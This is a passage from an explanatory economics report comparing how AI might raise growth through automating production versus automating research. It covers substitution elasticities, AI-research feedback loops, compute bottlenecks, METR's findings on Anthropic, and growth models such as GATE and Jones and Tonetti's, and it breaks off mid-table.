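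That makes one of his more hopeful examples doubtful. He points out that raising TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, roughly a 1.44-fold increase, would make people 50 times as rich after 150 years. A single improvement in AI couldn't sustain that faster growth. With returns of 0.32, a permanent 1.44-fold increase in yearly research eventually raises the level of TFP by only 12 percent. Growth would stay at 2.6 percent only if AI kept improving or kept taking over new tasks.

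Jones adds that the same kind of limit could arise a second time, between fields. If AI transforms software design but does little for construction, and people need both, slow progress in construction limits how much better software can raise output. Speeding up overall growth tenfold would then require AI to accelerate most fields of research, not just the easiest ones.

### How good is the evidence on substitution?

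Jones's exponent of −1 comes from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how a team's success varies with its members. The study covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The exponent was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1, which means that a weak member lowers a team's results more than a strong one raises them.

This is direct evidence about research, but it measures how well one researcher can replace another, not how well a million AI researchers could make up for a shortage of microscopes. The true exponent for AI might be closer to zero, since AI could reorganise a project around the equipment it has. It might also be further from zero, because a weak biologist can still do some biology, while researchers without a microscope may be unable to make the observations they need.

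Jones also argues from the history of computing. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics hasn't sped up nearly as much, so he concludes that other tasks must have held it back.

The example shows that a huge improvement at one task can have a modest effect, but it doesn't tell us much about the exponent. Suppose calculation makes up 1 percent of economic research. Even with an elasticity of 1, making calculation a million times as fast speeds up research by only 15 percent. At a weight of 10 percent, the same improvement would make research four times as fast. People might have noticed a gain that large, but ideas may also have become harder to find over the same period, which would have hidden some of it.

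The evidence is better for production. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, 2014) estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 between capital and labour in American manufacturing. The estimate is based on how individual plants respond to differences in local wages, and it allows for production shifting between plants that rely more on machines and those that rely more on workers. An elasticity of 0.7 means an exponent of −0.43. With Davidson's weights, unlimited cognitive labour would then raise output about fivefold, which is between his two figures.

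Applying 0.7 to research without further evidence would be a mistake, because the estimate describes how manufacturers choose between machines and workers that are already available. Part of the flexibility it measures comes from customers, who can switch to goods made in plants that use fewer workers. This kind of switching is harder in research, since a patient who needs a cancer drug can't use some other discovery that requires no clinical trial. But researchers can invent cheaper experiments, which gives them a flexibility that factories lack. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that in AI research, thinking can probably replace computing power more easily than estimates from other fields suggest.

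Even within manufacturing, the estimate comes from modest differences in wages, so it may not hold for much larger changes. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* raises this problem with a forecast of what would happen if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. An elasticity that looks high for small changes can fall very quickly as one input becomes abundant. At first, companies move remote workers into the jobs where they are most useful, but eventually only the jobs that require someone to be present are left. The comment also criticises estimates based on the pandemic, because the work that went remote then wasn't a random sample of all work.

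The evidence therefore supports an elasticity below 1 for both channels, which rules out the very high growth rates that the simpler formula gives when AI does few tasks. It doesn't support ranking one channel above the other. Davidson's view that research is less limited than production seems more likely to be right for fields that mostly involve thinking, while Jones's lower elasticity seems safer for medicine and other experimental work.

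### More machines, and robots to run them

The fourfold limit on production holds only while the stock of capital stays the same. If companies could build ten times as much capital to go with unlimited cognitive labour, Davidson's function would give 40 times today's output instead of 4. But his "capital" also has to stand for the physical labour of people who lift, carry and assemble, because his model includes only tasks that machines already do and cognitive tasks that AI could do.

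Labour receives about 65 percent of income in developed countries. If cognitive labour accounts for 50 percent, as Davidson assumes, physical labour accounts for 15 percent and machines for the other 35. With the same exponent of −0.5, unlimited cognitive labour and ten times as many machines would together raise output only about 15-fold, because the amount of physical labour stays the same. Even with unlimited machines, output could not rise more than 44-fold.

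Robots that could do the physical work would remove that limit, since companies can build more of them. In the example, if companies had ten times as many machines and used robots to increase physical work tenfold, output would rise back to 40 times its present level. Adding more robots and machines would raise output in proportion.

The process could also drive its own growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes a scenario in which investors use part of the economy's output to build factories staffed entirely by robots, and these factories produce more robots and more factories. At first they buy supplies from the ordinary economy, but they eventually outgrow it if they reinvest everything they make.

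A technical note for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) treats growth in a similar way. In its example, each dollar of annual output requires two dollars' worth of machines, so an economy that invested 30 percent of its output could expand its stock of machines by 15 percent a year, before allowing for wear. According to the note, the pace also depends on whether land, energy or materials run short, since robots can't produce more land.

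Capable robots may arrive well after AI that can do most office work. Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as continuing but slower than progress in cognitive tasks. Until then, AI could direct people through unfamiliar physical work, so that an untrained person with a headset could repair a boiler. This would make physical labour more productive, but each repair would still need a person.

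Robots would also loosen the limit on research by preparing samples and running laboratory equipment overnight. They would help research less than production when the delay comes from what is being studied. A trial that follows patients for five years, for example, would still take five years if robots did the laboratory work.

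## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Research on AI is the strongest case for the research channel because it produces more AI labour, which can do further research, whereas a better battery doesn't help anyone invent the next one. If a company halves the computation its models need, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips and set them to work on the next halving. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that this loop would keep accelerating once AI could do the whole job of developing AI, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system.

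Each halving takes more research than the one before, however, so progress speeds up only if AI labour grows faster than the difficulty.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI does all the software research at a company, the company buys no more chips, and nothing else limits the research. Software efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. The company also has twice as many AI researchers as it had for the last one. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

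2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last, even though nobody adds people or chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

| Returns to software research (r) | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time needed, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes a year |
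|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 2.5 | 1.3 times | 0.66 times | 2.9 years |

Davidson estimates that r is 1.25 for software, but his range of 0.8 to 5 includes values below 1, at which the loop dies out. The careers charity 80,000 Hours similarly writes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that r could be below 1, but that there is a good chance it is higher.

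With r at 1.25, the doubling times add up to 7.7 years, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. Something would stop the process before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the time between an improvement in AI and the next improvement it makes possible. If that time can't fall below some minimum, perhaps because a new model takes three months to train and test, growth can't become infinite in a finite time. It could still be faster than exponential, since each new generation might bring a larger improvement than the last.

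Progress can accelerate before AI replaces every researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as doing more work per chip and also taking over more of the tasks that only people could do. The second effect matters most once AI is plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.67 between research tasks and unlimited AI on the automated ones, total research rises with the cube of 1/(1 − f), where 1 − f is the share of tasks left to people. If each doubling of software efficiency cuts that share by 17 percent, for example from 50 to about 42 percent, research input rises 1.74-fold, which is the increase the next doubling needs when r is 1.25. If AI takes over tasks faster than this, progress accelerates while people still do a good part of the work. If it stops taking over tasks, the feedback loop fades.

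### Chips and factories

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the full-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories and power stations that the chips require.

The chip-technology loop needs a higher r than the software loop, because AI can't take over the 30 percent of chip research that Davidson assigns to equipment. If the equipment stays the same, doubling AI labour multiplies chip research by only 2^0.7, or 1.62. For progress to accelerate, 0.7 × r must exceed 1, so r must exceed 1.43. Davidson's estimate of 5.2 and his estimate of 4.3 for 2008 to 2018 are both far above that. If r is 5.2, each doubling of compute per dollar takes about 0.7 times as long as the last.

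Each round of the chip loop takes years, because new chips have to replace most of the old ones before the number of AI workers doubles. Software could go through several doublings in that time. A software loop is therefore more likely to come first, though it is also more likely to fade.

The full-production loop hardly depends on ideas, because a second chip factory can make as many chips as the first. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does the work of an office worker and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner can spend the profit on more chips, which earn more revenue. This loop belongs to the production channel, because sales of AI's goods and services have to pay for the next round of chips. If it is the strongest of the three loops, rapid AI progress would be evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view rather than against it.

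The loops also reinforce one another. Better software gives chip designers more AI labour, and better chips give software researchers more. If we call r times AI's weight in an activity the strength of its loop, the software and chip loops together produce acceleration when

software strength + chip strength > 1

Suppose AI does all the software research and r is 0.9, so the software loop alone would fade. If AI also does 5 percent of the cognitive tasks in chip research, its weight there is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The chip loop then has a strength of 5.2 × 0.035 = 0.18, and the total is 1.08. Because the returns to chip research are so high, automating a small part of it can raise the total above 1 and keep the combined loop from fading.

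Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to a network of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They also add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5 percent, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that scarce inputs don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

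### Experiments need computing power

Erdil and Barnett doubt that the software loop would last, because millions of extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and similar work, and only 10 percent to final training runs.

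If experiments have a weight of 30 percent in software research and the company buys no more chips, r must exceed 1.43 here too for progress to accelerate. Davidson's 1.25 is too low, and each doubling would take 7 percent longer than the last. His original estimate from image recognition, 2.5 before he halved it, is high enough at first. But if computing power and AI labour substitute poorly for each other, labour loses weight as it becomes plentiful. Acceleration then ends once AI labour has grown 3.5-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, about 12-fold with 0.67, and about 120-fold with 0.79.

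The weight of 30 percent may also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI labour had only that weight, r would have to exceed 3. Davidson's r is probably too high for this comparison, because he measured progress against the number of researchers, although their computing power was growing too.

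In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies respond when the price of computing power changes relative to researchers' pay. The more companies switch to whichever input has become relatively cheaper, the more easily one can substitute for the other.

In their baseline model, they estimate that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, in which case AI labour could keep software progress going on existing chips. Their second model accounts for the larger experiments that researchers need as leading AI models grow. Its estimated elasticity of substitution is about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

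Suppose a company triples its computing power for experiments in a year, while the largest training runs grow fivefold. Under the first model, the company has three times as much to experiment with. Under the corrected one, if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, it can do only three fifths as many experiments as before. In both cases the company has added researchers and kept making progress, and we can't tell from the spending data which description is right.

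Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate wages and research computing from limited data, and they hope to run randomised trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could gather evidence more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

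A software loop on fixed chips might also stall for lack of computing power to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements may help little without larger training runs. However, companies had reason to look for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might seek and find different algorithms.

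### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop without settling how computing power and labour combine. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, and call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results in one score. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

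- the returns to research, which they put at 1
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point
- the ECI points gained from better software, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of continuous growth

The 1 comes from dividing two growth rates that are about equal. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power for experiments. The 6.5 comes from the relation between models' scores and the computation used to train them. At that value, doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points to a model's score.

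The threshold follows from these two figures. When r is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so progress keeps its pace only if each doubling also doubles research effort. A doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the threshold would be met if moving from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

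Cunningham and colleagues know least about the second number, the gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which falls short of 15 percent even though Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

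Two of the authors, writing for METR, describe this calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Its weakest point may be its value for the returns to research, because estimates of software progress differ so much. The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9 percent a point |
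|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, main training stage) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models, main training stage) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

On the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the returns to research would fall to 0.7 in the case where they are now put at 1.

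Their paper also gives a way to estimate the gain per ECI point from budgets instead of surveys. If companies minimise costs, the share of the research budget that goes to running AI shows how much a little more AI labour would add. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by the value of better AI relative to more AI, which they put between 0.15 and 0.3. For a gain of 15 percent per point, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. If the relative value is only 0.15, even the entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. No laboratory has published this share.

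Both calculations describe the loop at one moment, and it could weaken after passing the threshold. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computation that step needs, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt.

METR saw something similar on a small scale when it let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour on this task costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, so it's fairly weak evidence about what larger research programmes could find.

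### Naam's critique and the evidence from Anthropic

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of his case rests on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, its models reached an 80 percent success rate without help only on tasks that would have taken a person about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than on average over the period. An estimate based on benchmarks put the task length for the same generation of models at about four hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times as hard as benchmarks suggest.

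*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Naam's other arguments: research has diminishing returns, faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money, and there is no sign of acceleration yet. It also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model to AI research and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, as they are elsewhere.

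The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, because researchers can check the answers and find many easy improvements by persisting. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, by thinking 10 times as fast and never stopping. But the experiments would still need chips. If experiments have a weight of 30 percent and the elasticity is 0.67, 50 times as much labour on the same chips speeds up research about sixfold.

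Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated looks weaker since November 2026, when METR reported on Anthropic after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

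AI did this mainly by assisting human researchers. That makes Naam's 15-minute figure less relevant, since a model that needs frequent help can still save its user a lot of time. But Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed. The case for acceleration depends partly on models that only Anthropic and METR have tested.

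Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that progress now sustains itself. When outside inputs grow steadily, a loop of strength s eventually makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be with no loop. A pace 1.9 times as fast would need a strength of 0.47 if the loop caused all of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it, which gives 0.42. Both figures are a little below the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply. Naam's claim corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. That fits only the bottom of the range METR reports, which runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

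The loop may also be stronger now than it was on average over the past year. Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months before with an earlier model. If research effort really doubled, and the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher, the loop passed the 15 percent threshold over those months. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and one person's gain at a task isn't the same as faster progress for the whole company.

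METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop further progress within 12 months, although it has little confidence in that conclusion. This counts somewhat against Erdil and Barnett, but it's hard to say how much, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's finding also concerns a company whose supply of chips is growing quickly, while Erdil and Barnett's objection is about what happens when the supply isn't growing quickly.

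### How faster AI research reaches GDP

Better AI adds nothing to output while its developer uses it only to build more AI. Three of the models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic hadn't released any of them when the report came out, so they hadn't affected customers' output, however much they had sped up research.

Once a company releases a better model, it can run it on chips it already has. But faster AI research has a large effect on GDP only if the new AI can take over more of the economy's tasks. Suppose AI does a tenth of the cognitive tasks in production, with as much work on each task as people do on theirs. If better software let AI do unlimited work on those same tasks but no others, output would rise by only about 16 percent, assuming elasticities of 0.67 and the same machines.

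Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this will follow automatically. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It may improve much more slowly at managing a building site or calming an angry customer. Laboratories could then see very fast progress on their benchmarks while little changed in most industries. The narrow abilities might eventually help improve the broad ones, for example if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

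Employers do not necessarily adopt AI as soon as it can do a new task. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that a technology usually does little for an industry until it is worth adopting, then raises productivity quickly for a while, and then stops raising it. Electrification followed this pattern. Faster AI research would make AI worth adopting sooner in many industries, and at closer to the same time, but each industry would still have to reorganise its work.

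Improvements that go through generic research take longer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) allow for a lag of a few years between an increase in AI research effort and the technological progress it causes. They think the lag would delay very rapid progress but not prevent it.

According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Three years of progress in one would bring everything AI can do forward by two years. If AI in production would otherwise have added 5 percentage points to annual growth, output would be roughly 10 percent higher than without the acceleration, provided that employers could adopt the new AI as quickly as it improved. If they needed those two years to adapt, output would be no higher at first.

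## What models that contain both channels predict

The production and research channels reinforce each other, so some economists have built models in which AI automates both production and research. In principle, switching off one channel in such a model shows how much growth is lost without it. Few of these economists have run that test for both channels.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, come closest to comparing the two channels directly. They ask what happens if machines take over production alone, research alone, or both. They compare each case with Nicholas Kaldor's 1957 observation that growth in output per person and labour's share of income both stay roughly constant over the long run. Automating production is enough to make growth speed up dramatically and labour's share fall toward zero. The effects of automating research alone are less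 certain. Growth could speed up if many machines can usefully work on research at once, but it could also stay limited.

### Production without research

In the simplest version of the production case, machines do all the work, including building more machines, so output can grow exponentially without any new discoveries.

Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate this process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by the computation needed to automate them and assume that AI can handle harder tasks every year. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 and workers' initial share of income at 66 percent. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at about 2 percent, as it has in rich countries. If machines take over every task within 20 years, growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. Apart from automation, technology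 stays the same throughout, so all of this growth comes through the production channel.

The 18 percent comes from a short formula:

(0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

In the model, a machine produces half its own value each year and loses a tenth of that value to wear. The 0.04 measures people's impatience, and the 2 measures how much they dislike postponing consumption. The output figure of one half is conventional in models of this kind, and nobody has estimated it from robots.

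Growth this fast also requires people to invest 56 percent of output, compared with about a fifth at the start of the simulation. In the model, they invest this much because machines are so profitable. If they invested only 30 percent, growth would settle at 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 5 percent a year. At 20 percent, investment would only just replace the machines that wear out. Automating every task overnight would raise output by just 31 percent with the machines the economy starts with, and nearly all the later growth comes from building more machines.

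AI also can't replace workers until someone builds the chips to run it. Korinek and Suh consider a case where AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks. At first there are no chips for those tasks, so people keep doing them at the usual wage. All new investment then goes into computing power until there is enough to replace the workers and the return on chips is no longer unusually high, which could take a long time. The production channel is faster than the research channel in these models, but it still depends on how quickly companies can build computing power.

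The nearest estimate for research alone is the earlier one by Besiroglu and colleagues, that deep learning could roughly double American productivity growth. That would add about one percentage point a year, far less than the production channel adds in Korinek and Suh's simulation. The comparison is unfair to research because Besiroglu and colleagues consider a technique that helps scientists make better use of computers, whereas Korinek and Suh let machines replace every worker.

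### The condition for explosive growth

Korinek and Suh then add research to their model and derive the condition under which growth becomes explosive, meaning that it accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the condition shows how the two channels combine.

Let Φ be the share of production tasks that machines do, and Γ the share of research tasks. Both shares include ordinary machines as well as AI. Suppose a discovery raises technology by 1 percent. Counting the machines that companies buy in response, output rises by 1/(1 − Φ) percent. Research gets its share of the new machines, so research effort rises by Γ/(1 − Φ) percent. But ideas have also become harder to find, and keeping technology growing at the same pace now takes 1/r percent more effort, where r is the returns to research. Growth explodes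 if effort rises by more than that:

r × Γ / (1 − Φ) > 1

The table shows how much of production machines would have to do.

| Share of research tasks that machines do | Share of production tasks needed if r is 0.32 | Share of production tasks needed if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 100% | 68% | any share |

Automating production can therefore make up for very little automation in research. As Φ approaches 1, each discovery vastly increases the number of machines, so research effort grows quickly even if machines do only a tenth of the research.

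Automating research can't make up for a lack of automation in production unless the returns to research are high. In this formula, Φ equals capital's share of income, which has averaged about 35 percent in the United States. If machines did all the research but only 35 percent of production, the left-hand side would be 0.32/0.65 = 0.49, about half of what an explosion requires. The returns to research would have to be above 0.65, about twice the usual estimate of 0.32 for the whole economy.

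Enough automation in production leads to an explosion only if machines also do at least some of the research. If people did all of it, output could still grow extremely fast, but it wouldn't become infinite in a finite time. Korinek and Suh therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that enough automation in production will always lead to an explosion. They ran their model without research, but they don't report a run in which AI automates research alone, so we have to rely on the formula for that case.

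The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution at 1. At a lower elasticity, extra machines add less and less to output as long as people have to do some tasks. The multiplier 1/(1 − Φ) then shrinks toward 1, so an explosion requires r × Γ to exceed 1. That is impossible when r is 0.32, even if machines do all the research. An explosion would then require automation of production to continue until no essential human tasks were left. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, automation keeps advancing, and output becomes infinite shortly after the tenth year.

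### Land and raw materials

Research matters more in the long run if production depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh model a case in which such a resource receives 10 percent of income. Each doubling of machines then lowers the return on further machines by about 7 percent, even when machines do all the work. Eventually another machine isn't worth building, and growth stops without research.

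Trammell and Korinek consider the same problem with technology that keeps improving. Output then grows at

growth of technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

If technology grows at 1 percent a year and capital's share of income is 33 percent, as it is now, output grows at 1.5 percent. If machines replace all labour and land receives 5 percent of income, capital's share is 95 percent and output grows at 20 percent. Stopping research in that economy would eventually lower growth by all 20 points, while keeping machines out of people's jobs would lower it by 18.5 points. Research is therefore slightly more important by this measure, although most of its effect comes through production, which builds more machines in response.

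This limit is probably far off. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 percent, with no clear upward trend, and note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. While the resource share is small, the limit also slows growth only gradually. The limit is a good reason to expect AI in research to matter most in the very long run, but AI in production could multiply output many times before then.

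### GATE has no generic research

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers production, software research and chip research. For simplicity, Epoch AI left out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI technology, and it acknowledges that the model can't show how other research affects productivity. A better battery or a new drug never raises output in GATE, so the model can't be used to tell whether AI adds more to growth through production or through research in general.

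In GATE, part of each year's output pays for chips, chip research and software research, which together increase effective compute. Some of that compute goes into training, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and the rest runs AI workers. The two uses can partly replace each other. In one of Epoch AI's examples, running a model with 100 times as much computation improves its abilities as much as making its training run ten times as large. AI workers raise output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

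In GATE, chip and software research follow the same kind of idea production function described earlier, with research spending as the input. AI helps research by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to spend on it. The equations leave out the direct effect of cheap AI researchers getting more done per dollar, so they may understate the value of AI research.

Switching off the production channel in GATE would eliminate all growth from AI, since effective compute has no other way to reach output. That result follows from how Epoch AI built the model, so it isn't evidence about the real economy. Switching off the improvement in chips and software would be more informative. Companies could still buy more chips, but each would do no more than today's, and prices would rise as the orders strained suppliers.

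Epoch AI designed GATE for exploring scenarios, and its growth path depends on the settings each user chooses. One setting can double the size of the production channel: whether people whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave work for good. If AI does unlimited work on half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.67, total labour input rises eightfold if the displaced workers move, but only fourfold if they leave.

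GATE also assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions and knows how AI will develop. Real investors are less certain, which tends to reduce investment in AI generally. They also collect only part of the benefit of research, which reduces investment in research specifically. Epoch AI offers optional settings to account for both problems.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, include generic research in their model and set many of its parameters by studying how automation has affected growth since 1950. Their central finding is that machines improve at their tasks much faster than people do at theirs. For example, computers have improved enormously since 1950, but a graduate working without one probably writes essays little better than a graduate did then.

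A company in their model replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes in later years, as the machine goes on improving. For the whole economy, this means that

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline covers workers' own improvement and any gains unrelated to machines. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the estimates are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2 percent a year, where 3.6 is how much faster machines improved than workers, in percentage points.

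Jones and Tonetti use these figures to test what happens when the production channel is nearly switched off. They assume that machines kept improving at their historical pace after 1950 but never took over another task. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the work left to people would have held back everything else.

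The same formula gives a rough version of the opposite test. If machines had improved no faster than workers, growth would have fallen to the baseline of −0.1 percent. Growth therefore depended both on better machines and on companies using them for more tasks. The losses from removing either one overlap, as in the earlier examples, so they don't measure each channel's share. The accounting also doesn't show how much of the improvement in machines came from research and how much from experience in making them.

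The estimates depend heavily on how much automation there has been, which nobody had measured. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in different years. By its estimates, the share of tasks done by machines in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually happened at half the pace the tool reported, the gap between machines and workers, which is the paper's main finding, falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is still a draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. The January version put the gap at 5 points or more, on a slightly different definition, while the March version puts it at 3 or more.

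### A slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas make machines better, which leads companies to automate more tasks. They also assume that research uses a constant fraction of output, so automating the production of goods automates research to the same degree. None of their simulations therefore has one channel without the other. In their model, the returns to research are one third, close to the 0.32 used in the earlier calculations.

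The model's predictions depend on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the rate seen in American business as a whole, growth rises very slowly, from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their rate of improvement has exceeded that of workers by 9.5 percentage points, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

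In the slower case, whether machines can eventually do every task makes little difference to growth over the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which 3 percent of tasks always need people with one in which machines take over the last task at a definite date. Growth is almost the same in both until well into the next century, when it becomes very slow in the first and explodes in the second.

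Their condition for explosive growth resembles Korinek and Suh's. One percent more ideas makes machines 4.13 percent more productive in the slower case and workers 0.5 percent more productive. If capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent, the strength of the feedback is

(1/3) × (0.5 + (0.36/0.64) × 4.13) ≈ 0.95

Growth explodes if this exceeds 1. For the computer industry, 4.13 becomes 9.96 and the strength is about 2.

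The slower case is so close to the threshold that a capital share of 38 percent would cross it. The actual share was 42 percent in 2023, which would give a strength of 1.16. But crossing the threshold would make little difference for a long time. An economy with that strength and 2 percent growth today would take about 300 years to explode, according to a rough formula from Jones and Tonetti. Over the next few decades, the speed of the feedback matters more than whether it is technically explosive.

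### Separating the channels in Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti automate both channels together, but their long-run equations can be used to separate the two effects roughly. The table assumes growth rates for research effort and shows how fast output per person would eventually grow with and without further automation in production. If only people do research and their number grows with the population, research effort grows at 1 percent a year. The second row assumes that AI raises this to 10 percent.

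| Yearly growth in research effort | No further automation in production | Automation continues, machines improve as in all business | Automation continues, machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
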